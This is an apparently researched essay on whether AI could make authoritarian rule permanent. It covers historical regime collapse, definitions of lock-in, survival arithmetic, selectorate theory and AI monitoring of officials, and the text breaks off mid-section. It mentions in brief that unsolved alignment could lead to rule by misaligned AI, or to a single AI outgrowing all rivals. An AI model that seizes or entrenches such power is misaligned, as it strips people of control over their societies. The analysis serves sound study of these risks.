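# Authoritarian lock-in and the loss of human agency through AI over the next 20 to 40 years

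## The question and how authoritarian regimes have ended so far

Authoritarian lock-in is a possible future in which a dictator, a party or another small group holds power so securely that nobody can ever remove them. People who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often discuss it together with the loss of human agency, a possible future in which people have no real influence over their societies even though there is no dictator.

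A dictator today needs soldiers, police and clerks, grows old, and has rivals abroad. One fear is that AI could free a dictator from all of these limits. Another, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, is that companies, armies and ministries might hand one job after another to machines because the machines do it better or more cheaply, until no institution depends on what people want or on the work they do. This could happen without a dictator, and elections might still take place.

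No country has reached either condition, so arguments about them must rely on the historical record and on reasoning about what AI could do. The record is far richer for dictatorship. Any claim about permanent rule has to start with that record, because it implies that the things that have ended dictatorships so far will stop ending them.

### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a given human. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), the most detailed study of whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, uses this as its working assumption. Cost matters because a machine that can do a policeman's job at a hundred times a policeman's wage changes little for a ruler. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Finnveden and colleagues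 do not think their argument needs it.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers or controllers intend. If a tyrant controls the system, alignment makes it useful to the tyrant. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if alignment remains unsolved and people keep building more numerous and more capable systems that they cannot control, the likely alternative to a stable human institution is rule by misaligned AI.

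Authoritarian rule is government by people whom the governed cannot remove or hold to account. Totalitarian rule also tries to control private life and belief. The distinction owes much to the Spanish sociologist Juan Linz, who had lived under Francisco Franco. According to an account in the political scientist Yascha Mounk's newsletter, Linz saw that Franco's Spain was clearly not a democracy, but it was also quite unlike Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union. The word "authoritarian", which until then had described a type of personality, came to be used for a type of regime.

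Totalitarian governments, unlike Franco's, tried to remake people. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) makes this distinction in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. These governments killed over 100 million civilians but needed only a small part of that brutality to stay in power. The rest served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. A regime can therefore stay in power without trying to remake people. Much of the disagreement about how long dictatorships last comes from treating these two goals as one.

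The research institute V-Dem classes about half the world's countries as autocracies, according to a profile of "stable totalitarianism" by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours adds that the world has become slightly less democratic over the past twenty years. There will probably be dictators in a position to try whatever AI makes possible.

### Why 20 to 40 years

Arguments about permanent rule often cover thousands or millions of years, and nobody can check a forecast that long. Twenty to forty years is about one political generation, long enough for a regime to replace its leader, an event that has changed many regimes.

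Unless medicine advances a great deal, almost every dictator now in office will have handed over power, lost it or died within forty years. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. A ruler of 65 will be 85 in twenty years and 105 in forty. Longer lives are one explanation Nyrup considers for the rise. Another is that dictators have become better at avoiding removal, which would make turnover less likely.

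Stalin dominated the Soviet Union for about 25 years, and Mao ruled China for 27. A forty-year window is also long enough to cover a reign of that length and the decade or so after it, when the ruler's successors decide how much of his system to keep.

### Caplan's argument

Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes ended quickly because of their nature or because the world got lucky. In extracts from the chapter posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), he wrote that if their short lifespan is inherent, totalitarianism hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk, but if it was an accident, later totalitarians could learn from their predecessors' mistakes and stay in power indefinitely.

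Put together from the extracts and from a 2018 interview that he gave to 80,000 Hours, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A totalitarian regime in full vigour is very hard to overthrow from within, because anyone who criticises it expects to die.
2. The main regimes therefore ended by other routes. Foreign armies destroyed one of them, and in the others new leaders relaxed control after the founder's death.
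3. The new leaders relaxed control because they had lost faith in the system.
4. They lost faith in large part because freer countries were visibly richer. Totalitarian economies are uncreative and at best keep living standards where they were, so the gap widened every year.
5. The regimes could not simply block out the view. A state that cuts itself off from foreign ideas falls behind its military rivals, and a state that keeps up with them has to let its future leaders see how other people live.
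6. Take away the freer countries, or take away the need for successors, and most of what brought these regimes down is gone.

Caplan calls the fifth step the totalitarian dilemma. The military half of it has parallels before the twentieth century. A country can safely refuse a technology as long as nobody who has it arrives. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but Finnveden and colleagues note that the arrival of an American fleet in 1853 pushed its government to take them up again.

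Foreign defeat ended Nazi Germany. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years before the Allies destroyed it in war. It never had to function under a second leader, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how the regime would have aged. Cambodia's Khmer Rouge also fell to a foreign army. It killed about a quarter of the population in four years and lost power when Vietnam invaded. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Caplan stressed that Cambodia had no nuclear weapons. In his view, once Stalin had them, nothing in the outside world could have forced him to do anything. If he is right, nuclear-armed dictators have been protected from foreign overthrow since 1949, regardless of AI.

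The Soviet Union after Stalin is Caplan's best case. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, the new leaders made policy changes that, Caplan says, people would have been shot for suggesting while Stalin lived. The killing fell sharply. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power much later, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. Caplan's fellow blogger Arnold Kling blamed the collapse on the moral rot of corruption. Caplan (2010) replied that the moral rot had been worst in the 1930s, when the regime was most stable. He argued that Gorbachev's generation were half-hearted communists, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people, starting with active dissidents, and kept power.

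Readers of Caplan's post raised two objections. The first was that mass murder would not have made the Soviet Union any richer. That is true but doesn't refute Caplan's claim, since North Korea has been poor for decades and its rulers are still in power. Economic failure gave Soviet leaders a reason to reform, and their reluctance to shoot people helps explain why reform ended their rule. The second objection was a question about how a system that rewards ruthlessness ever promoted someone like Gorbachev.

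In a later discussion that Caplan hosted on Econlib, a reader suggested why a dictator's successors might be milder. A rising dictator eliminates everyone who is almost as ruthless, and once in power watches for anyone who might become so, which leaves milder people to take over when the dictator dies. The same reader thought family succession might prevent this, since a father can trust a son enough to train him in brutality. Another reader, commenting on the Econlib extracts of 2005, thought dynasties would tend to weaken because the children of formidable founders are usually less formidable. These arguments are speculative, but they offer a reason why softening after the founder's death might be a regular tendency, whereas Caplan's account relies more on what the successors saw abroad.

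China after Mao fits Caplan's account only in part. Deng Xiaoping let people resume relatively normal lives and moved towards a market economy, much as one would expect from his argument, but the Communist Party stayed in power. Caplan himself said in 2018 that one could no longer reasonably call China totalitarian. The regime had given up trying to control everything, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin's death, 38 years before its own Communist Party collapsed. Caplan's argument therefore explains the loosening of totalitarian control much better than the end of authoritarian rule.

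Martin Dimitrov's *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* describes communist regimes as the longest-lasting type of non-democratic regime to emerge since the First World War. Ten fell between 1989 and 1991, in Eastern Europe and Mongolia, and five survived: China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba. The ten collapses were not independent, so they are weaker evidence of fragility than the count suggests. Most of the Eastern European leaders depended on Moscow, and they all became vulnerable at once when Gorbachev came to power. The book attributes communist resilience largely to institutions that adapted. Seeing richer neighbours may therefore lead an elite to change the system in order to save it, rather than to lose confidence in it.

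North Korea is the hardest case for the fourth step. Its elite has a rich, free and Korean-speaking country next door, yet the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice. A foreign example evidently influences only leaders who are open to it. On the night Kim Jong-il died, Caplan told his children that anything might be happening in Pyongyang, including the murder of the heir. A couple of years later Kim Jong-un had his uncle executed, and by 2018 Caplan was almost ready to bet that Kim would rule until he died.

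Caplan argued that the technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and that the political danger is movement towards world government, because a totalitarian state covering the whole Earth would have no foreign rivals and no richer neighbours to be compared with. He thought such a state might last a thousand years or ten thousand, but he put the chance of one emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand at only 5%.

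### How autocrats lose office

Caplan worked from a handful of famous regimes, but political scientists have also counted the ordinary ones. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. It defines a regime as the formal or informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who has a say in choosing them and their policies. By that definition, a coup in which officers from one ethnic group displace officers from another is a change of regime, even if daily life feels the same.

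The definition distinguishes three kinds of event that people tend to treat as one. In Egypt, assassins killed President Anwar Sadat in the hope of ending the secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, from Sadat's circle, took over and kept the regime in place. In Iran in 1979, protesters drove out the Shah, and clerics set up a new autocracy. In Tunisia in 2011, protests forced Zine Ben Ali to flee, and soldiers and civilians who had supported him worked together to move the country towards democracy.

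Egypt followed the most common pattern. About 55% of leadership changes in autocracies left the same group in charge. The other 45% ended the regime, but more than half of those regimes gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than 25% of leadership changes led to democracy. Geddes and colleagues find that democracy has become a more likely result since the end of the Cold War. It is less likely where one person had wide personal control over policy or where force or violence ended the regime.

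How stable dictatorships appear depends a good deal on which events count as the end of a regime. Treating every change of leader as an end understates the stability of autocracies by about half, while counting only transitions to democracy overstates their survival by 100%. Geddes and colleagues, for example, classed Iran as continuously autocratic since 1925, although it had two regimes in that time with almost nothing in common.

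Countries have gone for generations without governing themselves, but no single leadership group in history has held power indefinitely with its own aims intact. Anyone who argues that AI will make authoritarian rule permanent therefore has to specify whether they mean the ruler, the group or only the absence of democracy, because the evidence against permanence is stronger for some of these than for others.

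Dictators who are forced out are mostly removed by people close to them. *Archigos*, a database of political leaders, records approximately 145 irregular exits from office between 1945 and 2015. Coups account for more than half of them, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of irregular transfers of power. Coups here are removals by the military or other members of the government, without foreign support. Another dataset, which covers 1950 to 2024, has 245 removals by coup. Nine extra years can't explain so wide a gap, so the totals must depend heavily on what coders count as a coup. Both datasets also include elected leaders. They support the broad claim that insiders are the main danger in irregular removals, but I would not use them to estimate a precise share among dictators.

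Popular revolts also depend on insiders. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish between rebellions that succeed because essential supporters, such as the army or the security forces, join in or stand aside, and rebellions that could win even if those supporters fought to the end. Tunisia's was of the first kind. Unarmed crowds rarely beat an army that is willing to fire, so the outcome usually depends on what soldiers and officials decide. Caplan (2007), in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated how much the threat of revolution constrains dictators. Mises held that they must follow public opinion or face overthrow. If Caplan is right, the people who carry out a dictator's orders are a stronger check than the public, which is why researchers worry so much about AI replacing them.

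### If dictators did not age

Stalin sponsored research into life extension in the hope of becoming immortal. Caplan estimates an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling today if the research had worked. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to test that sort of claim against data and described the result in a podcast interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

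Sandberg took databases of political leaders, with indices of how authoritarian each one was, and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the risk of losing power at a given moment for a leader who still has it. In its standard form the model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

where t is time in office, h₀(t) is the baseline risk that all leaders share, x is a characteristic such as age, and β measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the risk. With an estimate of the effect of age in hand, Sandberg could model a world in which leaders do not grow older. They stayed in power four years longer on average. The starting average was about 12 years, so abolishing ageing lengthened the typical dictatorship by a third.

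New dictators are in great danger because many enemies surround them. The danger falls as they remove rivals, stays low for a time and then slowly rises, partly because they age. Relatively few die of natural causes, and most are brought down by other powerful people in the regime who tire of waiting to take power.

However, a small increase in the average time in power can more than double the number of very long reigns, which are the ones that matter for the lock-in argument. As a rough calculation, suppose the risk of losing power were the same every year. An average of 12 years in power then means a yearly risk of about 8.3%, and an average of 16 years means 6.25%. The chance of lasting forty years rises from 3.6% to 8.2%. Sandberg's real curve is not flat, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

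When 80,000 Hours put Sandberg's finding to Caplan, he accepted that ordinary dictators often lose power before they die. He did not see this among the "real hardcore totalitarian ones", where Pol Pot was the only exception he could name. Nikita Khrushchev also lost office while alive, but he had been winding the terror down. Caplan's reply is plausible but rests on very few rulers. It also selects them partly by their success, since a would-be Stalin whose colleagues removed him early would not be remembered as a hardcore totalitarian.

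Sandberg's estimate undermines the simple version of the succession argument, in which death is the main obstacle to an eternal dictator. It does not affect Caplan's main point, because Sandberg measured how long leaders stay in power, while Caplan was explaining what their successors do. The estimate is also less secure than its frequent repetition suggests, because five years after the interview, Finnveden and colleagues still listed the full results as forthcoming.

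A ruler faces several risks at once, and removing one leaves the others in place. A regime has an even chance of surviving forty years if its total yearly risk of collapse is about 1.7%, and a thousand years if it is about 0.07%, which is less than a hundredth of the average dictator's risk. No single invention that deals with one cause of collapse would bring the total close to that lower figure.

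### What an argument for permanent rule has to remove

80,000 Hours groups the causes of past collapse under war, resistance and failed succession. Finnveden and colleagues add changes in technology and society. With the cases above, the list comes to nine, and an argument that AI could make a regime permanent has to deal with every one of them:

- Foreign powers defeat the regime in war or intervene against it. To remove this cause, the regime must be able to deter or overpower every other state, or there must be no other state.
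- Freer and richer countries discredit it in the eyes of its own elite. Either those countries disappear or the elite stops caring about the comparison.
- The leader ages and dies, and the successor wants something else.
- Leaders who could hold on by force choose to loosen their grip, as Gorbachev did. A ruler who lives for ever might still have a change of heart.
- Generals, ministers or bodyguards carry out a coup.
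- Soldiers and officials refuse to act against a revolt, or join it.
- The population rises and wins even though the security forces stay loyal.
- The economy fails, and the ruler can no longer pay supporters or keep up with rival armies.
- New technologies and ways of living favour different values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and made hierarchy more acceptable, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Neither change needed anyone to set out to overthrow a government.

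## What it means for a political order to be locked in

A regime that dealt with all nine of these dangers would last a very long time. Whether it would also be locked in depends on the definition, and the most influential writers on lock-in define it differently. One definition would include any efficient police state, while another is so strict that no political order in history has come close to meeting it.

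### From "impossible to change" to "unlikely to change"

In his book *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes features of the future as locked in when they are "almost impossible to change". He classifies existential catastrophes, events that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, by which aspects of the future they lock in. Such a catastrophe could lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation continues in a terrible form.

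That definition is close to ordinary usage, but it doesn't specify who must be unable to make the change. Finnveden and colleagues rejected it for this reason. They were thinking of beings designed to dislike certain changes. An AI police force built to want the regime to survive would be physically able to stop defending it, but would never want to. There is no clear answer to whether such a force "can" change the regime, but there is, at least in principle, an answer to how likely it is to do so.

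The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar objection about human rulers in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A powerful group might shape society in a certain way indefinitely because its members never change their minds, although they could at any time, and nothing would then stop them from altering society. MacAskill regards these as some of the central cases of lock-in, but they don't count as lock-in if "impossible to change" means impossible for anyone.

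Ord's wording would be too broad even if it specified that the governed are the ones who lack the ability. By definition, the governed cannot remove an authoritarian ruler. Franco's Spain would therefore count as locked in, although it became a democracy within a few years of his death. How powerless people are matters a great deal, but it is a poor guide to how long they will stay powerless.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by probability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a real chance. The probabilities are those that an imaginary observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. Someone who says that an institution is 50%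 likely to be very stable is therefore unsure whether this observer would expect it to last.

Under this definition, a locked-in future can still contain a lot of change. MacAskill gives the example of a society stuck in cycles of boom and bust. He also imagines either the United States or China becoming the hegemon, a power nobody can resist, after the invention of superintelligence. The way the winner governs might change dramatically over the centuries, but which country won could still affect the long-run future.

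Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned with global value lock-in, in which powerful actors who might have ended up with any of many different values all come to hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. Lock-in need not be permanent, but it must last for millions of years and make a substantial difference to how valuable the long-run future is. A ruling group can keep power while its values change. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power after Mao but gave up much of what he wanted, so its survival was not value lock-in even on a small scale.

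They acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current opinions for all time from a society that has thought hard, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind. Ord's wording separates the two cases better, because people in the thoughtful society still have a way out.

### Persistent path-dependence

MacAskill calls theirs the best definition of lock-in he knows of, but prefers a broader idea. He was answering the objection that the effects of almost anything people do now will "wash out" over long enough periods, with human extinction as the one exception. To answer it, he needs effects that meet three conditions. In the notes to the collected essays, Forethought's *Better Futures*, he matches them to the labels contingency, persistence and significance:

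- Contingency: the effect could easily not have happened if history had gone differently.
- Persistence: it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, assuming that life is long.
- Significance: it predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

Without a requirement of significance, the concept of lock-in would cover trivial things. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that anyone who shines a laser pointer at the sky can be reasonably confident that, in a billion years, certain photons will be passing through a region of space they would otherwise have missed. This effect is contingent and extremely persistent, but nobody has a reason to care about it.

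An effect that meets all three conditions counts as persistent path-dependence. MacAskill sees no sharp line between this and lock-in, because nobody has fixed how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". For him, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. He adds that the word "lock-in" confused people while he was drafting the essay and can make them underestimate what smaller changes of course might achieve.

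### Five hard cases

| Case | Almost impossible to change? | Long-run uncertainty much reduced? | Persistent path-dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea since 1948 | For its people | No | No sign of it yet |
| The US Constitution | Hard, but possible | No | Possibly |
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a qualification |
| A world dictator who might reform | For everyone else | Depends on the chance of reform | Yes |
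| A constitution that only a vote can change | The voting rule, yes; the laws, no | The voting rule, yes; the laws, no | Yes, if the rule lasts and matters |

The Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78 years, and its subjects have had no means of removing it. The country's long-run future is still open, because the regime depends on human guards and a human heir, and much stronger powers surround it. Nor does the regime dominate a substantial fraction of the world. 80,000 Hours argues that a totalitarian regime seeking stability would first have to gain such dominance, through conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government, and then entrench it.

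The US Constitution has been in force since 1789. It can be changed, and Americans have amended it 27 times. But John Adams, later the second president, wrote in 1787 that the institutions being made in America would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and that if they started out wrong, they would never return to the right path except by accident. Assadi calls this remark prophetic in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*.

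MacAskill thinks something like this could still come true. The founders' liberal values have lasted about 250 years in altered but recognisable form. If the United States gets to superintelligence first, and AI systems then enforce institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have liked. The effect would be contingent and persistent, but it is harder to call it predictable, because nobody in 1787 could have foreseen AI. Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, the sharp fall in uncertainty would probably come when AI systems took over enforcement, and the Constitution would be one reason those values were in place at the time.

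Finnveden and colleagues list human extinction as a lock-in event, but MacAskill is less sure what it locks in. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space. If both chances are exactly half, the region stays empty in only a quarter of cases, and another species or aliens live there in the rest. The value of preventing extinction then depends on whether these replacements would be better or worse than us, which requires judging the quality of civilisations much as we have to when assessing a world dictatorship.

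The definitions differ most clearly on a dictator who rules the whole world but might reform. He can change the system, so on a strict reading of Ord it is not locked in. How much long-run uncertainty remains depends on how likely he is to change it and on whether that chance recurs. A small chance that recurs every year can leave the future more open than a larger chance that comes only once. Suppose he never ages and has a 0.5% chance each year of giving up power. The probability that he is still ruling after 500 years is about 8%. Now suppose instead that there is a 90% chance he will never give up power and a 10% chance he will do so within a decade. The probability that he is still ruling after 500 years, or 5,000, is 90%.

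MacAskill accepts that such a dictator might cede power or reconsider his values, but regards the dictatorship as clearly path-dependent. A dictator may well want to entrench his power, so the risk of entrenchment rises once he has it. He is also less likely to reconsider his values, because moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate, and nobody can make him do that.

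The last case is a constitution that only a vote can change. Finnveden and colleagues allow for institutions that are stable against everything except certain people's decisions. Here the voting rule is locked in, but the laws that people vote for are not. The hard question is whether voters may abolish the vote. If they may, the constitution can turn into a dictatorship by its own procedure, and it is only as secure as the voters' wish to keep it. Forbidding abolition requires something that can stop a majority for as long as the constitution lasts and that the voters cannot remove.

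In all five cases, we can't say whether the political order is locked in without specifying which feature of it we mean. The feature could be a family's hold on a country, a set of values, a voting rule or simply the absence of democracy, and one of these can be secure while another could easily change.

### Lasting a long time

It is tempting to treat a very old regime as a nearly permanent one. Some simple arithmetic shows how far apart these are. The figures are illustrations and not estimates for any real country. If a regime has the same chance p of falling every year, the probability that it survives t years is

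S(t) = (1 − p)^t

A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 74% chance of surviving 30 years, so someone born under it could easily grow up, work and raise children without seeing it fall. But its chance of surviving 1,000 years is only about 0.004%, or roughly one in 23,000.

North Korea's age is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 46% chance of lasting 78 years, and at 2% a year the chance is still about 21%. There have been hundreds of autocratic regimes since 1946, and people discuss North Korea partly because it survived.

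The formula requires a known yearly chance of collapse, which we don't have. This matters because, as Tarsney explains, if the chance is fixed but unknown, each year without a collapse makes the lower values more believable. Suppose a regime is equally likely to be fragile, with a yearly chance of 1%, or solid, with a yearly chance of 0.01%. Its probability of surviving 1,000 years is then about 45%, nearly all of it from the possibility that it is solid. Averaging the two yearly chances before applying the formula would give 0.6%.

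Even a modest probability that a regime is of the solid kind dominates any forecast about the very long run. A few decades of observation do little to show which kind a regime is. The solid regime survives 30 years with probability 99.7% and the fragile one with probability 74%, so we should expect either to survive. Seventy-eight years of survival would raise the probability that the regime is solid only from 50% to 68%. Anyone who wants to know within a generation whether a dictatorship is permanent will have to look at how it holds power rather than how long it has lasted.

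### The absorbing-state argument

One argument for expecting lock-in needs no information about any particular regime. It borrows an idea from Markov processes, which are models in which the chance of moving to each possible next state depends only on the present state. An absorbing state is one that the process can enter but never leave. MacAskill mentions it in the notes to *Better Futures* as a way to model lock-in. Applied to dictatorship, the argument goes like this:

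1. A permanent dictatorship is possible, and once the world has entered one, it never leaves.
2. In every year in which the world is still open, there is some constant chance p of entering it.
3. The probability of staying out for t years is (1 − p)^t, which gets as close to zero as we like if t is large enough.
4. Given enough time, the world almost certainly ends up in the permanent dictatorship, however small p is.

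If the chance of entering a locked-in state is 0.1% each year, the probability of having entered one passes 50% after about 700 years and 99% after about 4,600. Over 40 years it is only about 4%, so even if the argument is sound, we can infer little from it about the next few decades.

Finnveden and colleagues use a general version of this argument, in which the stable state can be of any kind, and consider it a solid reason to expect that society will eventually stabilise some of its features. Holden Karnofsky describes an asymmetry in *Weak point in "most important century"*, an essay on what he thought was one of the least developed parts of his argument about AI. A society that does not want lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, but one that does want it might need only a few years to fix things indefinitely. Karnofsky also imagines digital people, minds that run on computers,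 who could live through a great deal of history before the end of this century.

No political order has proved permanent so far, but past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot and stays there. The comparison does not show that history has a stable state to settle into. The argument also needs something that would stop political change, as friction stops the ball. MacAskill's candidates include an end to ageing, to technological surprises and to interference by rivals. Whether AI could bring these about is a separate and largely technical question.

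### Other places to end up

The argument as stated has only one absorbing state, and it breaks down if there are others. Suppose the world can also enter a free order that is equally permanent. If the yearly chance of entering the dictatorship is a and the yearly chance of entering the free order is b, the probability that the world ends in dictatorship is

a / (a + b)

If a is 0.1% and b is 0.3%, the result is 25%. Making both chances ten times larger or smaller changes how soon the world is likely to settle, but not the odds of where it settles, which depend only on the ratio of the two chances. The world can therefore be almost certain to settle eventually and still have good odds of ending up free.

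However, the free order has to be as hard to leave as the dictatorship. If it has even a 0.01% chance each year of turning into a permanent dictatorship, and no permanent dictatorship ever turns back, the original conclusion still holds but takes longer to come true. Karnofsky thinks a free and changeable world might survive if people deliberately protected it. Such protection would itself be a kind of lock-in, and the reply to the absorbing-state argument works only if it is possible.

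Competition might also push the world to settle into a state that almost no one would have chosen, which Assadi calls an "evolutionary" future. For example, early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. The industrial revolution later transformed farming societies. Assadi suggests that if technology stops advancing, whatever practices are competitive at that point might remain dominant indefinitely. A world government or strong coordination between several powers could prevent this. It could also be prevented if defence were so much easier than attack that each place could ignore the competition. But world government is also the development that Caplan most feared would make totalitarianism permanent, so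 reducing one kind of lock-in may raise the risk of another.

The yearly chance of entering the dictatorship might not stay constant either. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the probability that the world ever enters the dictatorship is only about 13%. Finnveden and colleagues give a good answer to this. If stable states that now seem fairly likely become permanently very unlikely, something must have made them so, and that is already a minimal form of stabilisation. Their answer supports the claim that some features of society will eventually settle, but not the claim that dictatorship will be one of them.

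### When leaving is rare but possible

The conclusion that the world will end up in a permanent dictatorship depends mostly on the premise that the world can never leave one. If there is instead a fixed yearly chance of leaving, however small, every dictatorship eventually ends and the conclusion is false.

If p is the yearly chance that the world enters a dictatorship and q is the yearly chance that it leaves one, then over the long run the world spends p / (p + q) of its time under dictatorship. If p is 0.1% and q is 0.01%, that share is 91%, and each dictatorship lasts 10,000 years on average. People living under one would take little comfort in the prospect of freedom for their descendants 300 generations later.

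Even rare exits affect what people today can achieve. Tarsney models a world in which later events sometimes push civilisation into or out of a desirable state, regardless of its previous state. After one such event, civilisation's starting point no longer matters. With the same figures for entry and exit, a world that begins free is about 33 percentage points more likely to be free after 1,000 years than one that begins under dictatorship. After 10,000 years, the difference is about 0.002 percentage points. Preventing the dictatorship would greatly benefit people in the first thousand years but have almost no effect on the distant future. In MacAskill's terms, the effect would be contingent but not persistent.

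The economist Robin Hanson doubts that exits can ever be ruled out. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier book of MacAskill's, he argues that lock-in requires one power to keep its values stable and impose them everywhere forever. The only proposed scenario that he thinks comes close is a single AI rapidly outgrowing everything else, and he is sceptical of it. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its control would not be secure forever.

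Hanson may well be right that no lock-in would be literally permanent. But Finnveden and colleagues allow for this kind of ending, and they count values that stay fixed for a billion years until aliens arrive as locked in. His more serious objection is his doubt that any power could hold on for even a small part of that time. Exits from dictatorship have so far come mostly through people, such as soldiers who refused to shoot, colleagues who staged a coup, or heirs who wanted something else. Whether q could ever get close to zero therefore depends first of all on whether a ruler could do without such people.

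## What AI changes for a ruler who depends on other people

Stalin signed lists of people to be shot, but other people compiled the lists, made the arrests and did the shooting. A modern dictator also needs police officers, intelligence analysts, censors, propagandists and bureaucrats, and he can't fully trust any of them. They may shirk, steal, lie, leak or conspire against him, as the political scientist Seva Gunitsky writes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). The piece introduces an essay on AI and autocracy that Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier published in *Foreign Affairs*.

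### The loyalty problem

Talented subordinates are the most dangerous to a ruler. A general who wins wars has his soldiers' admiration and the skill to plan an operation, and a coup requires both. Dictators have therefore usually chosen subordinates more for loyalty than for ability. The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote that totalitarian rulers replace talented people with "crackpots and fools", whose mediocrity is the best guarantee of their loyalty.

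Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. Rulers who favor loyalty end up with a state that governs badly and copes poorly in a crisis. Three of the Soviet Union's five marshals died in Stalin's purges of the late 1930s, and the Red Army then struggled against Finland, a far smaller country.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a paper on "degenerate autocracy", sets out a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Its examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's on Kuwait, which subordinates who knew better had no chance to stop. One possible mechanism is that a ruler who has killed many people has more to fear from losing office, so he has more reason to surround himself with flatterers, whose bad advice makes him more enemies.

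Lost wars and failing economies have ended dictatorships. If AI gave a ruler competent servants who could not betray him, it would reduce those dangers as well as the danger of a coup.

### Selectorate theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, presents a general theory of this dependence. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a two-party democracy the coalition is roughly half the voters, and in a military junta it may be a few dozen officers. A leader with a small coalition can buy its support with money, jobs and permission to steal, but a leader with a huge one cannot afford to bribe each member and instead provides things that benefit everyone, such as roads and courts.

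A stripped-down version shows why supporters stay loyal. Suppose a ruler collects revenue R each year and needs W supporters out of a selectorate of S people. A challenger offers to share out his whole first year's revenue among those who defect, which gives each of them R/W. After that he chooses his coalition afresh, so a defector has only a W/S chance of a place in it. If supporters value next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, the smallest share of revenue that keeps them loyal is

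(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, a ruler who needs the support of half the selectorate must pay out about 18% of revenue. A ruler who needs only 10,000 people from a selectorate of a million must pay out about 10%, because his supporters know they are easy to replace.

Now suppose AI lets the second ruler manage with 100 supporters instead of 10,000. The total bill stays at about 10%, and each of the remaining 100 costs roughly a hundred times as much, because a challenger can offer the whole budget to them too. This crude model leaves out fear, for example, and assumes that those 100 people could hand the state to a rival. But it suggests that a ruler gains much less than one might think from replacing most of his supporters, and gains a lot only when he no longer needs any of them.

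### Watching officials

Gunitsky and Schneier argue that autocrats can use AI to escape the trade-off in two ways, by monitoring their subordinates more closely or by replacing them. In a separate academic paper, Gunitsky calls these "agency alignment via monitoring" and "agency alignment via substitution". "Agency" here is the economist's word for one person acting on another's behalf, not human agency.

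Officials can resist orders partly because their superiors don't know what they think or do all day. Maria Nagawa argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) that AI is making this easier to find out. States are collecting more data on their staff, and AI tools can merge records once kept in separate systems, so illiberal leaders can identify and punish large numbers of people they consider disloyal. Rulers could always use informants for this, but informants have their own interests, which can affect what they report.

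China has tried using AI to monitor its own officials. Its Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well. The bureaucrats it monitored put pressure on local governments, which began rolling the system back in 2019.

This is one case, but it shows a weakness in monitoring as a remedy. The officials being monitored still ran the local state and had enough influence to get the monitoring reduced. A ruler who needs his officials can monitor them only as closely as they will tolerate, unless he is prepared to dismiss many of them at once.

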